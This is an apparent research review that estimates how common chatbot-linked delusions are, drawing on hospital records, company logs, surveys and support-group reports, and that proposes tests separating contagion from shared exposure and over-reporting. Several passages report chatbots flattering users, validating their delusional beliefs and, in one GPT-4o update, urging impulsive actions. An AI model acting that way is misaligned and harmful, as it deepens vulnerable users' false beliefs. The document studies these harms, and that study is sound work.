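Garland observes that "moral panic" has become a standard retort in public debate, but people apply it selectively. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several sociologists declined to use the term even though they noted that the reaction mostly fitted it. Garland thinks they were reluctant to challenge people's grief and fear. The families in the chatbot stories are grieving too, which is a reason for tact but isn't evidence that their explanation is correct.

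Cohen also studied the opposite failure, denial, in which people insist that nothing happened, that what happened was something else, or that it was justified. Attributing the harm solely to an earlier illness is a claim of the second kind. It is sometimes true, but it needs evidence from the person's history, as does the claim that a chatbot caused the harm.

Waiting for good evidence also has risks. Orben cites the scholar David Collingridge, who argued that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, people depend on it so heavily that controlling it is slow and expensive. But Orben considers it extreme to restrict every new technology until its makers prove it harmless, because that would also delay its benefits.

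## What clinics, company logs and surveys have counted

By late 2026, researchers had counted chatbot harms in hospital records, company logs and surveys, not just news articles. Their estimates range from 1 in 100,000 people a year to 7 in 10,000 ChatGPT users a week. Much of this gap comes from counting different kinds of cases, in different populations and over different periods.

### Hospital records in Nashville and Denmark

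The largest clinical count comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched mental health patients' notes from December 2022 to mid-April 2026 for words related to AI. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes to remove chance matches. Of 215,712 patients, 73 remained. The notes on 28 described chatbot use that had made their psychosis worse, which the researchers called AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use. The other 17 had used chatbots for ordinary purposes, such as finding recipes.

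Twenty-eight out of 215,712 is 0.013 per cent, or about 1 in 7,700. The paper's results section gives this as a share of all patients receiving mental health care, but its discussion describes it as "conditional on a patient receiving a psychosis diagnosis". The results section is almost certainly right. A large medical centre treats many people for depression and anxiety, so it is very unlikely that all 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) also describes the 215,712 as patients who received mental health care.

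Bergson and colleagues required a psychosis diagnosis for the cases but not for the 215,712 patients they divided by. If 5 per cent of those patients had a psychotic disorder, the rate among that 5 per cent would be about 1 in 385, twenty times the published figure. They do not report the real share, so readers cannot calculate the rate among people with psychosis from the paper.

Seventeen of the 28 patients with AI psychosis (61 per cent) were in their first psychotic episode. The share was 29 per cent among those with AI-themed delusions and no recorded chatbot use, and 18 per cent among the ordinary users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. Julia Sheffield, one of the team, told Psychiatric News that these patients are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them.

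That is plausible, but the way doctors write notes could produce the same pattern. A doctor looking for the cause of a new illness may blame a chatbot, but might treat similar chatbot use as incidental in someone who has been ill for ten years. People in a first psychotic episode were also not necessarily well before it. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 in a first episode did, though some of them may have received it only for that episode.

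The researchers also sorted the 28 cases by the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous had proposed. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in 6 and a catalyst in 3. One case fitted none of the roles. Raters agreed on 83 per cent of these judgements, but they worked from doctors' notes, not chat logs. Nobody has validated the scheme clinically.

The count of 28 is probably too low. Far more than 17 patients with psychosis must have used a chatbot harmlessly in more than three years, so staff evidently recorded little chatbot use. Some of the 28 other patients, who had AI-themed delusions, may also have used a chatbot without anyone noting it. If chatbot use had made all of them worse, the count would double to 56. The search also left out anyone who became manic or suicidal without psychosis. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence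 (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, describes an even stricter filter, which kept only patients whose primary diagnosis included psychosis.

Vanderbilt's clinicians began the study after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News. Hospitals that notice such a rise are more likely to count their cases than hospitals that don't, so Vanderbilt's rate may be higher than the typical hospital's.

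An earlier Danish study covered more kinds of harm but used fewer search words. A team led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of 53,974 patients whom the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services had seen between September 2022 and June 2025. The team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and common misspellings, which it got from ChatGPT (Petrova 2026, *AI and mental health*). Of more than 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms, and these came from the records of 126 patients.

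Two researchers read the 181 notes and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the main problem in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. The rest included mania and compulsive checking by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. The researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for instance to ease loneliness.

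The 38 patients are 0.07 per cent of the total, or about 1 in 1,400. Counting only delusions gives about 1 in 4,900, still higher than Vanderbilt's 1 in 7,700, even though the Danish study covered a shorter period and ended before most of the news coverage. This doesn't mean that Danish patients were at greater risk, because Østergaard's team had more text to search. They had about 200 notes per patient, while Bergson and colleagues report fewer than three records per patient, although the two hospital systems may define a record differently. The Danish researchers also counted any case in which they thought a chatbot had potentially contributed to the symptoms.

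Staff in Denmark did not routinely ask about chatbots, so this count is probably too low as well. Surveys cited in *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* suggest that between a quarter and half of people use chatbots for mental health, though some of these surveys included only chatbot users. Even if just one Danish patient in twenty had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 2,700 people, and the notes recorded chatbot use for fewer than 5 per cent of them. But it would be wrong to multiply the 38 harmed patients by twenty, because staff are more likely to write about a chatbot that features in a delusion than one used for an everyday task.

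The number of notes mentioning chatbots rose during the study. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says that part of the increase probably came from staff becoming more aware of the technology. The university's announcement says that notes about harmful use increased, but the study reported the increase for all notes containing a search term, including those about harmless use. Østergaard also calls the 38 patients "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many cases went unrecorded, but his team had no way to estimate how many.

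### What companies find in their logs

AI companies can look for signs of illness in people who never see a doctor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 per cent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages can't be added together.

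ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and *An Echo Chamber of One* calculates that 0.07 per cent of them was about 560,000 people. The article adds that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the estimate and that it doesn't separate AI-associated delusions from other psychosis. Some of these people would have been psychotic or manic that week even if chatbots had never existed, so 560,000 is not a count of people ChatGPT has harmed.

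Many of the users OpenAI flagged may not have been ill. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect enough real cases, and when a condition is rare, false positives can outnumber real cases. Suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A system that recognised 160 of them and wrongly flagged just 1 in 2,000 of the other users would flag about 660 people, or 0.07 per cent. About three-quarters would be false alarms. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimate for such errors. The system would also miss some real cases, because a psychotic person who only asks ChatGPT for recipes gives no sign of being ill.

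A weekly figure is also hard to turn into a yearly one. If completely different people showed signs each week, about 3.6 per cent of users would show them at some point in a year. If the signs lasted four months, the median length of symptoms in the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, the yearly figure would be about 0.2 per cent.

Bergson and colleagues write that their 0.013 per cent "converges with" OpenAI's estimates, but it is close only to the 0.01 per cent of messages, and a share of patients over more than three years can't confirm a share of messages. The Danish figure for all possible harms matches OpenAI's 0.07 per cent of weekly users even more closely. That is also a coincidence, because the Danish figure includes eating disorders and excludes people who weren't psychiatric patients.

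OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer estimate, and it warned that later ones might not be comparable. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania had stayed the same, their number would have grown from 560,000 to more than 700,000. But OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's models since it made the estimate, and the users and the company's methods may also have changed.

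In a later Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million Claude conversations, partly by whether they could lead the user to form distorted beliefs about reality. The tool rated this potential as severe in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about 1,140) and found signs of actual distortion in 0.048 per cent (about 720).

These figures count conversations, so one heavy user could account for dozens. A distorted belief is also not necessarily a delusion. In the researchers' example, an AI assistant leads someone to think that a forest with endangered species is degraded scrubland. On the other hand, the tool looked at each conversation separately, so it could easily miss a delusion that grew gradually over many chats.

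Sharma and colleagues also studied conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Potentially harmful ones became more common, particularly after May 2025. This broader category included conversations in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. The researchers are unsure why it grew, but say different people may have started giving feedback. Users rated these conversations more favourably than average, so a company that relied on complaints would probably miss many of them.

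### Asking people about their friends

A survey can find people who have neither seen a doctor nor told a chatbot anything alarming. In 2025 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander asked readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He did not announce the topic in advance, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. *In Search Of AI Psychosis* reports that 4,156 people answered. About 1.7 per cent said yes, and they described 77 cases in total.

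Alexander assumed that each reader had 50 relatives and co-workers, which made 150 people with the 100 friends. The calculation is then:

4,156 readers × 150 people = 623,400 people

77 cases ÷ 623,400 people = about 1 in 8,100

Alexander rounded this to 1 in 10,000 and treated it as a yearly rate, because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. If the 77 cases had built up over two years, the yearly rate would be half that.

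To check the method, Alexander asked the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. The same calculation gave 0.3 per cent for twins, compared with a known rate of 0.4 per cent, and 1.2 per cent for Michaels, compared with 1.3 per cent in the United States. This is good evidence that 150 people per reader was a reasonable assumption, because if readers had been thinking of only 75, the calculation would have given about half the known rate of Michaels.

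The check is much weaker evidence of whether readers noticed the delusions around them. People know their friends' names, but a co-worker can hide a delusion, and missing such cases would make the estimate too low. Readers also had no reason to count someone called Michael from outside their 150 closest contacts, but they may have included a memorable case of delusion from outside that group, which would make the estimate too high.

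The descriptions show how loosely readers used the term. Alexander could classify 66 of them, and 6 did not involve psychosis at all, for example because the person merely treated a chatbot as a romantic partner. The other 60 fell into four groups:

- 19 people already had a psychotic illness, such as schizophrenia.
- 19 had other major risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories.
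- 16 had no known risk factors and had become somewhat eccentric but otherwise remained mostly normal.
- 6 had no known risk factors and had become fully psychotic.

Alexander used the last group, six of the 60, to estimate that chatbots make about 1 in 100,000 previously healthy people psychotic each year. The friends or relatives who described these six people mentioned no risk factors, but they may not have known about an earlier illness or drug use.

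Neither of Alexander's figures exactly measures the rate of AI-associated delusions, because the lower one leaves out people whose existing illness grew worse and the higher one includes people who had no psychosis. Removing the 6 misreported cases and the 16 merely eccentric people leaves two-thirds of the descriptions. If the same share holds for all 77 cases, about 51 remain, or 1 in 12,000. This estimate depends on where one draws the line between eccentricity and delusion, since some people in the eccentric group believed that their chatbot had "awoken".

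Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often discusses AI, are not typical of the public, though Alexander points out that their friends and relatives are probably less unusual. He intended only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the survey is good enough for that.

### Reports to a support group

The Human Line Project used a web form to invite people to report harm. The responses can't show the rate of harm in any population, because nobody knows how many people saw the form or how many harmed people chose not to fill it in. Morrin and colleagues, most of them at King's College London, received 237 responses and kept 185 after removing duplicates and those with too little detail. The project's founder, Etienne Brisson, is a co-author of the study, though the King's researchers coded the accounts independently.

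The count of 102 accounts with delusions depends heavily on judgement. The paired raters initially agreed on only 71 per cent of accounts when deciding whether delusions were present, and a third rater settled the rest. Short descriptions written after the event often left out how firmly the person had held the belief.

The questions on the form also influenced the results. The version for relatives and friends included a question on whether the person had said the AI was conscious, alive or a real person. Belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme, appearing in 47 of the 102 accounts with delusions. It may really be the most common, but it was also the only belief with its own question on that version of the form.

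The version for relatives and friends had no question about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Only 9 per cent of their accounts mentioned one, compared with 55 per cent of the affected people's own accounts. The overall figure of 32 per cent is therefore probably much too low, and could easily mislead readers into thinking that most of these people had been well before they used a chatbot. Raters suspected a first mental illness in 45 per cent of all accounts, but this was one of the judgements on which they agreed least.

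The form also had no question for relatives about what the chatbot had written. In 50 of the 102 accounts with delusions, raters found that a chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. The true number could be higher, because relatives may never have seen the conversations. Fewer than half of the accounts said when the harm began, so the cluster of cases in mid-2025 is also uncertain.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

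Psychiatric patients should have a much higher rate of chatbot-linked delusions than people in general, but some of the reported rates are similar. Delusions linked to chatbots were found in about 1 in 4,900 psychiatric patients in Denmark and 1 in 7,700 mental health patients at Vanderbilt, while Alexander's survey found AI psychosis in about 1 in 8,100 friends, relatives and co-workers. Either the hospitals missed most of their cases or the survey counted many people who were not ill.

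At the survey's rate of 1 in 8,100 people a year, around 170 of the Central Denmark Region's roughly 1.4 million residents would be affected annually. Østergaard's team found 11 patients there with chatbot-related delusions in the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, or about 4 a year. Many of the survey's cases were probably too mild to reach a psychiatric service, and Danish staff probably didn't mention chatbots in their notes on many patients who did reach one. People in Denmark may also have used chatbots less than the friends of people who read a blog about AI.

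The counts can't be added together either, because the same person may be counted more than once. A man in Nashville who became deluded while using ChatGPT could appear in Vanderbilt's records, OpenAI's weekly estimate, a friend's survey answer and a form his sister filled in. Reviews can make such duplication harder to spot. For example, *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists an entire review of 36 media-reported cases as "Case 13".

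These counts record cases in which someone noticed a connection with a chatbot, or in which software found possible signs of illness in a conversation. None of them measures whether psychosis has become more common overall since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The table shows how the counts differ.

| Source | What it counted | Out of | Period | Result | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use had made worse | 215,712 mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | 28 (0.013%) | Too low, because notes rarely mention chatbots |
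| Central Denmark Region | Patients with any possible harm from chatbot use | 53,974 psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | 38 (0.07%), including 11 with delusions (0.02%) | Too low, though the chatbot may be incidental in some cases |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, whatever the cause | Weekly ChatGPT users | One week in 2025 | 0.07% | Unclear for illness; too high for harm that ChatGPT caused |
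| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | 1.5 million Claude conversations | Each conversation on its own | 0.076% | Too high for delusions, but misses those that build up over many chats |
| Astral Codex Ten | People who seemed to someone close to them to have AI psychosis | About 623,400 friends, relatives and co-workers | Assumed to be one year | 77 (about 1 in 8,100) | Unclear, because it misses hidden cases and includes mild ones |
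| Morrin and colleagues | Accounts that described apparent delusions | 185 accounts sent to a support group | Form open August 2025 to February 2026 | 102 (55%) | Gives no rate for any wider population |

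## Tests that separate contagion, shared exposure and over-reporting

None of the counts from clinics, companies and surveys explains why reports of chatbot harm have multiplied. A simple formula sets out the possible reasons:

Reports = true cases × chance that someone recognises and reports a case

True cases = background + shared exposure + contagion

Background cases are people who would have become deluded without a chatbot but whose illness happened to involve one. Shared exposure adds people harmed by a common cause, such as a model update, and contagion adds people who picked up a belief or a prompt from someone else.

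Suppose a country has 200 true cases in one quarter and 400 in a later one, after a model update and a wave of news stories.

| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Background | 160 | 160 |
| Shared exposure | 20 | 200 |
| Contagion | 20 | 40 |
| True cases | 200 | 400 |
| Chance of recognition and reporting | 5% | 25% |
| Reports | 10 | 100 |

Reports rise tenfold although true cases only double, because each case is now five times as likely to be counted. Someone who assumed that this chance had stayed at 5 per cent would estimate 2,000 true cases, five times too many. Cases caused by contagion also double, because the update created more cases from which the belief could spread. The belief is no more contagious than before, since each case leads on average to 0.1 further cases in both quarters.

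The number of reports isn't enough to separate these explanations, because 2,000 cases, each with a 5 per cent chance of being reported, would also produce about 100 reports. Some reports may also concern people who were never deluded, which would inflate the count.

### When attention changes the count

Drug regulators have the same problem. They collect reports of side effects from doctors, patients and companies, and publicity about a side effect prompts more people to report it, which researchers call notoriety bias. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* gives the example of heart failure in people taking DPP-4 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drugs. Reports became more frequent after official warnings, before anyone had established a link. Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about related drugs, as may have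 happened with other statins after the withdrawal of cerivastatin, which could cause severe muscle breakdown.

Publicity can increase reports of harm even if harm itself does not increase. *Evaluation of link between COVID-19 adjacent spike in hydroxychloroquine use* cites an estimate that only about 6 per cent of side effects reach reporting systems like the American one. From that level, full reporting alone could multiply reports almost seventeenfold. The effect is also uneven. People more readily report conspicuous events such as suicidality than subtle ones, according to *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events associated with selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor*, a 2026 study of antidepressants in young people. A suicide linked to a chatbot is likewise easier to notice than dependence that develops slowly.

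Recent studies have found that notoriety bias, the increase in reporting caused by publicity, matters less for detecting side effects than researchers once thought. A rise in reports after publicity needs checking, but it may still reflect real harm.

Google Flu Trends shows why searches can be a poor substitute for reports. From 2008, Google used people's searches to estimate how much flu was circulating. The estimates missed much of the first wave of swine flu in 2009, and in early 2013 they were about twice the official American figure for doctor visits. David Lazer and three colleagues calculated in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of 108 weeks. News about a bad flu season may have led healthy people to search, and Google had also changed its search engine in ways that encouraged health searches. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

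Searches for "AI psychosis" are even harder to interpret. Fractl, a marketing agency, reported 150,000 Google searches for the term in one month of 2025, up 2,285 per cent over the quarter, which implies about 6,300 at the start. Journalists, students and worried relatives all search for a new term. People discovered that Google Flu Trends was wrong by checking it against doctors' independent counts of flu patients, but nobody keeps a similar count of AI-associated delusions.

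### Model changes and news stories, by date

Any test that relies on timing needs the dates of changes to the chatbot and of peaks in coverage. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI, Lopez's *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, and *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a study of the main Reddit group about ChatGPT.

| Date | Change to ChatGPT | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o | |
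| 30 July 2024 | Advanced Voice Mode | |
| Late 2024 | | Stories about people using chatbots for therapy |
| 27 March 2025 | GPT-4o update that Lopez suspects of starting the spiral personas | |
| 10 April 2025 | ChatGPT starts to draw on past chats | |
| 25 April 2025 | Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Complaints about flattery go viral |
| 28 April 2025 | OpenAI begins to withdraw that update | |
| May 2025 | | *Rolling Stone* on spiritual delusions |
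| 13 June 2025 | | *The New York Times* on users "spiraling" |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o, which returns for paying users within days | |
| August 2025 | | More *New York Times* stories, on delusions and on a teenager's suicide |
| 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026 | | All 71 articles in Hudon's review |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | |

Many of these events fall too close together for monthly data to separate. Three changes to ChatGPT and a rollback happened within about a month in spring 2025, and the *Rolling Stone* story, the earliest report of ChatGPT-induced psychosis that Dai and colleagues know of, appeared just afterwards. Events in August were also close together. The Human Line Project's form opened on the day OpenAI released GPT-5, and on 11 August the psychiatrist Keith Sakata wrote in a post quoted by Dazed that he had seen 12 people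 hospitalised that year and that "AI psychosis" was "spreading fast".

Researchers can easily attribute a change to the wrong event. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) reports that views of a 2023 editorial by Østergaard, the psychiatrist behind the Danish count, rose from about 100 a month to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Dolan links the rise to both news coverage and the sycophantic update, but OpenAI had begun withdrawing that update on 28 April, so the coverage is the more likely cause. The views measure interest in the subject, not how many people were ill.

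### One case definition, applied without the dates

Case counts over time are hard to compare if the definition of a case loosens as the label spreads. Researchers can guard against this by fixing the definition first. They might count a person only if a false belief began or worsened during chatbot use and the person held on to it despite clear evidence against it. A rater who knows that a report arrived just after a famous case may read more into it, so the researchers would then delete dates, model names and mentions of news stories from all the reports, shuffle them and have two raters judge each one. They would restore the dates only after the ratings were complete.

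If people are applying the label more loosely, the share of reports that meet the definition should fall as the number of reports rises. A steady share would rule out looser labelling as the explanation for the rise, but people might still be recognising more of the true cases. This test can't separate shared exposure from contagion, because both produce real delusions.

Morrin and colleagues did part of this by having two raters judge each of their 185 accounts, though they don't mention hiding the dates. The raters' initial agreement of 71 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who guessed would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

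κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa was 0.52 for delusions, so the raters' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect. This value implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 39 per cent of accounts. With judgements this uncertain, a small shift in the raters' standards between early and late reports could look like a trend.

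### Dating cases by when the harm began

Charting cases by onset date keeps late reports of old harm from looking like new cases, and each explanation should produce a different pattern. If the only change is that people recognize the harm more often, reports should jump after a news story while onsets stay level, and many of the new reports should describe old harm. Shared exposure should produce a sudden rise in onsets among users of the changed model, wherever they live and whomever they know. Contagion should usually produce a slower rise, with later cases appearing among people who had contact with earlier ones.

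Onset is hard to date when an illness develops gradually. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) describes a typical path from everyday use, through a search for patterns, to a fixed belief and withdrawal from other people. Someone who started using a chatbot in January, first voiced an odd idea in March and was certain of it by May has three possible onset dates. Researchers would have to choose one of these markers and use it for every case.

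In Morrin and colleagues' data, onsets cluster in mid-2025, which is consistent with an effect from a model change that spring. But only 86 of the 185 accounts gave a date, and 53 of those 86 came from relatives and friends, so the cluster mostly reflects what people other than the user remembered.

The form's opening dates could also have created much of the cluster. It accepted accounts from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. Suppose that harm began each month for 20 people who would eventually report it, and that each was equally likely to do so in the month it began or in any of the next nine. Those ready to report before August would have had no form to fill in. The form would then collect 6 of the 20 people whose harm began in January 2025, 12 from each month between April and August, and only 2 from January 2026. Even with a constant rate of harm, about 58 per cent of the recorded onsets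 would fall between April and September 2025.

This calculation depends on the assumed delays. If people who wanted to report harm in early 2025 waited for the form, a constant rate would produce no rise in the spring, so a rise in the data would be better evidence of a real change. The fall after September is much less informative under either assumption, because people whose harm began late had little time to report it.

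The team could correct for some of the reporting delay if the form recorded when each account arrived. For example, if past accounts showed that only a fifth of people report within two months, the researchers could multiply the count for the last two months by about five. The correction would be rough with so few dated accounts, but it would show whether the apparent decline at the end of 2025 remains after adjustment.

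### Model updates against news peaks

If a model change causes harm, onsets should rise after the change and fall after its reversal, even in weeks without news coverage. If news coverage drives reports, they should rise after each big story, whichever model people are using. If onsets also rise after the stories, that would suggest the coverage itself was causing cases.

The closest thing to this test is Dai and colleagues' study of 137,154 posts to r/ChatGPT between December 2022 and November 2025. A language model labelled the posts by topic. For each topic, the researchers fitted a line to its share of posts on day *t*, and allowed the line to bend only on the dates of twelve major model releases:

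share(t) = β₀ + γ₁·max(0, t − τ₁) + γ₂·max(0, t − τ₂) + …

Here τ₁ is the date of the first release and γ₁ is the change in slope on that date. Each term is zero until its release. The team repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the posts and kept a change in slope only if it appeared in at least half of them.

Posts about emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7 per cent of the total in January 2023 to 3.0 per cent in November 2025. Posts about attachment to ChatGPT grew from 0.6 per cent to a peak of 3.8 per cent in April 2025. Both shares began growing faster when GPT-4o was released in May 2024, a year before the *Rolling Stone* story, so coverage of chatbot psychosis can't have started the rise. Posts about AI consciousness also peaked in April 2025, at 2.8 per cent, and did not return to that level when coverage became much heavier in the summer. This is some evidence that news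 stories were not creating believers, although some believers had probably moved to the new groups that Lopez describes.

The study is weaker evidence that GPT-4o was the cause. Dai and colleagues let the line bend only on release dates, so the method would attribute a change caused by something else, such as a news story, to the nearest release. They note that several product changes came close together, including an earlier memory feature in April 2024, and make no formal causal claim. A repeat of the analysis could also let the line bend on the dates of news stories, and on some invented release dates to see how often it bends there too.

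The formula also allows changes in slope but no sudden jumps, so it would describe an immediate effect of GPT-4o on everyone in much the same way as a habit spreading from user to user. About half of each day's posts came from people posting for the first time, so a few prolific users can't account for the rise. But newcomers may well have read other people's posts before writing their own. The posts also describe attachment and emotional support, which most people experience without becoming ill.

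Clinical records support the same conclusion, but with less evidence. Bergson and colleagues found that 24 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis at Vanderbilt entered the notes after GPT-4o's release. That period made up 57 per cent of the study, so about 16 cases would have fallen in it if they had been spread evenly over time. The excess is unlikely to be due to chance, but many more people were using chatbots by then and doctors had more reason to ask about them. The dates show when cases entered the notes, not when symptoms began, and the records mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases.

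OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 is a plausible cause of harm but a poor test. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. But the company began to withdraw it after three days, and accounts dated only by month can't show what happened in that period.

GPT-4o's retirement in February 2026 is a weak test for a different reason, because only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose the model on a given day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Even if GPT-4o made a delusion ten times as likely, retiring it would have cut total cases by less than 1 per cent. To detect an effect, researchers would have to follow the people who were still using it.

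A better comparison comes from August 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Free users and subscribers could read the same news, but if GPT-4o was causing harm, new cases should have fallen more among free users. Subscribers are probably heavier users, so the test should compare the change in each group's rate, not the overall rates.

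Unannounced changes to the models make all of these dates less certain. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that one version of GPT-5 had reversed its behaviour within two months. It also found that in ChatGPT, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour per reply as GPT-5. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly as it did in ChatGPT, so a researcher who tested only the developer version would have misjudged what users were exposed to. Researchers could run the same scripted conversations in the ordinary interface every week, record how the chatbot behaved, and compare that record with the dates on which people fell ill.

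### Conditions that coverage should not affect

Researchers can also look at outcomes that the news never mentioned. Use of the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine rose sharply early in the COVID-19 pandemic, and reports of pemphigus, a rare blistering disease, rose among people taking it. Heavy coverage of the drug might have encouraged people to report side effects of every kind, but it gave them no particular reason to report pemphigus, since the researchers who studied the rise knew of only one earlier case report linking the disease to the drug.

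The equivalent for chatbots would be a harm that a flattering model might cause but that doesn't appear in stories about "AI psychosis". Eating disorders are a candidate because the Danish team found five patients whose eating disorder a chatbot might have worsened. A doctor who has read about "AI psychosis" will probably ask a deluded patient about chatbots, but has less reason to ask a patient with anorexia. If notes on both kinds of harm increased after a model change, better recognition of delusions could not fully explain the increase. If only the notes on delusions increased, media coverage would be a more likely explanation, though a model might also affect delusions alone.

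Other useful comparisons are harmless chatbot use and delusions about AI in patients with no recorded chatbot use. Vanderbilt's records contain both, but Bergson and colleagues report the number of cases after GPT-4o's release only for patients whose psychosis a chatbot had worsened. If notes about harmless use, such as for recipes and homework, grew just as fast, wider use and more thorough note-taking would be enough to explain the increase. If delusions about AI grew as fast among patients with no recorded use, it would probably be because AI had become a more common theme in delusions.

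Other companies' chatbots can serve the same purpose. An update to ChatGPT should harm only people who use ChatGPT, while a news story may prompt reports about every chatbot, just as the withdrawal of cerivastatin may have prompted reports about other statins. Morrin and colleagues' accounts are too few for this comparison. ChatGPT features in 126 of the 185 accounts. If people dated the harm equally often whichever chatbot they used, only about 27 dated accounts would concern other chatbots or an unnamed one.

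Comparing the total number of people with psychosis would detect only a very large effect, although it would be the most natural comparison because relabelling can't change the total. In a region with 1,000 first episodes of psychosis a year, the figure would typically vary by about 32 in either direction by chance, which would easily hide 20 extra cases due to chatbots.

### Overlap between independent lists

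Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method works for two lists of patients from the same place and period:

estimated true cases = (cases on list A × cases on list B) ÷ cases on both lists

Suppose a hospital lists 40 people with AI-associated delusions, a local support group lists 30, and 6 people are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 6, or 200 cases. A year later both lists have doubled, to 80 and 60. If 24 people are on both, the estimate is still 200, and the lists grew only because each includes twice as large a share of the cases as before. If 12 people are on both, the estimate is 400, and the number of cases has doubled.

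The method assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here because the Human Line Project puts willing members in touch with journalists, so its members are more likely than other affected people to appear in the news. The overlap between the lists would then be too large and the estimate too low. If growing publicity strengthened this link, a real increase could look like better recognition.

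Lists based on news stories are the easiest to compare. *The Psychogenic Machine* refers to an earlier collection of 17 possible cases from the media, and Hudon and two colleagues published their data on 36 cases. Matching the two lists would show how much of the later coverage repeated older stories. It would not be a good way to estimate how many people were ill, because journalists read each other's work and tend to choose the same dramatic cases.

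A comparison between clinics and support groups would be more useful but harder to arrange, because the Human Line Project removed names and other identifying details before it sent its accounts to the researchers. With people's consent, clinics and support groups could convert names and birth dates into the same scrambled codes and compare only the codes. This would still not separate contagion from shared exposure, but the people on the lists could also say whether they had met or read each other's posts before they fell ill.

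### Following copied text

Copied text, such as an odd string from a seed prompt, is the most direct evidence of contagion. To look for it, researchers would need a dated collection of seed prompts and chat logs from affected users. They could pick out strings of eight or more words that the same models don't produce without a seed prompt, then search for them in users' messages, not the chatbot's replies. A match would point to contagion only if the user typed the string before showing any sign of the belief.

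The logs of 19 people that Moore and colleagues analysed include at least one obvious case to test first. A user who had been discussing mental health problems eventually gave the chatbot a large amount of text about AI consciousness, "emergence" and superintelligence. If that text was already online, somebody else had probably influenced the conversation. But the user supplied it late, so the test should also check whether the user already held the unusual beliefs.

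*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) applies such tracing to Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. The researchers found that a story about AI agents becoming conscious first appeared on the evening of 28 January. They then found 14,783 pieces of content on the theme, 88.3 per cent in new posts and the rest in replies, and took this as a sign that the theme had not spread through conversation. This does not quite follow, since an agent can read one post and then write a new post of its own. A different recurring phrase was in the platform's own instructions to the agents, and its use fell sharply after a restart disrupted the automatic suggestions. An observer who had not seen those instructions could easily have mistaken this shared exposure for contagion.

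### What researchers can do now and what needs company logs

Nobody appears to have run the full set of tests on AI-associated delusions. The table shows how far each has got.

| Test | Done by late 2026 | Possible now | Needs company logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed definition, raters blind to date | Paired raters, with no mention of blinding | Blind re-rating by the King's College London team, which holds the full accounts | No |
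| Onset dates | A chart of 86 accounts, without correction for reporting delays | The correction, if arrival dates exist | For exact dates |
| Model changes against news | Reddit posts against model releases only | Adding news dates to the same posts | To know who had which model |
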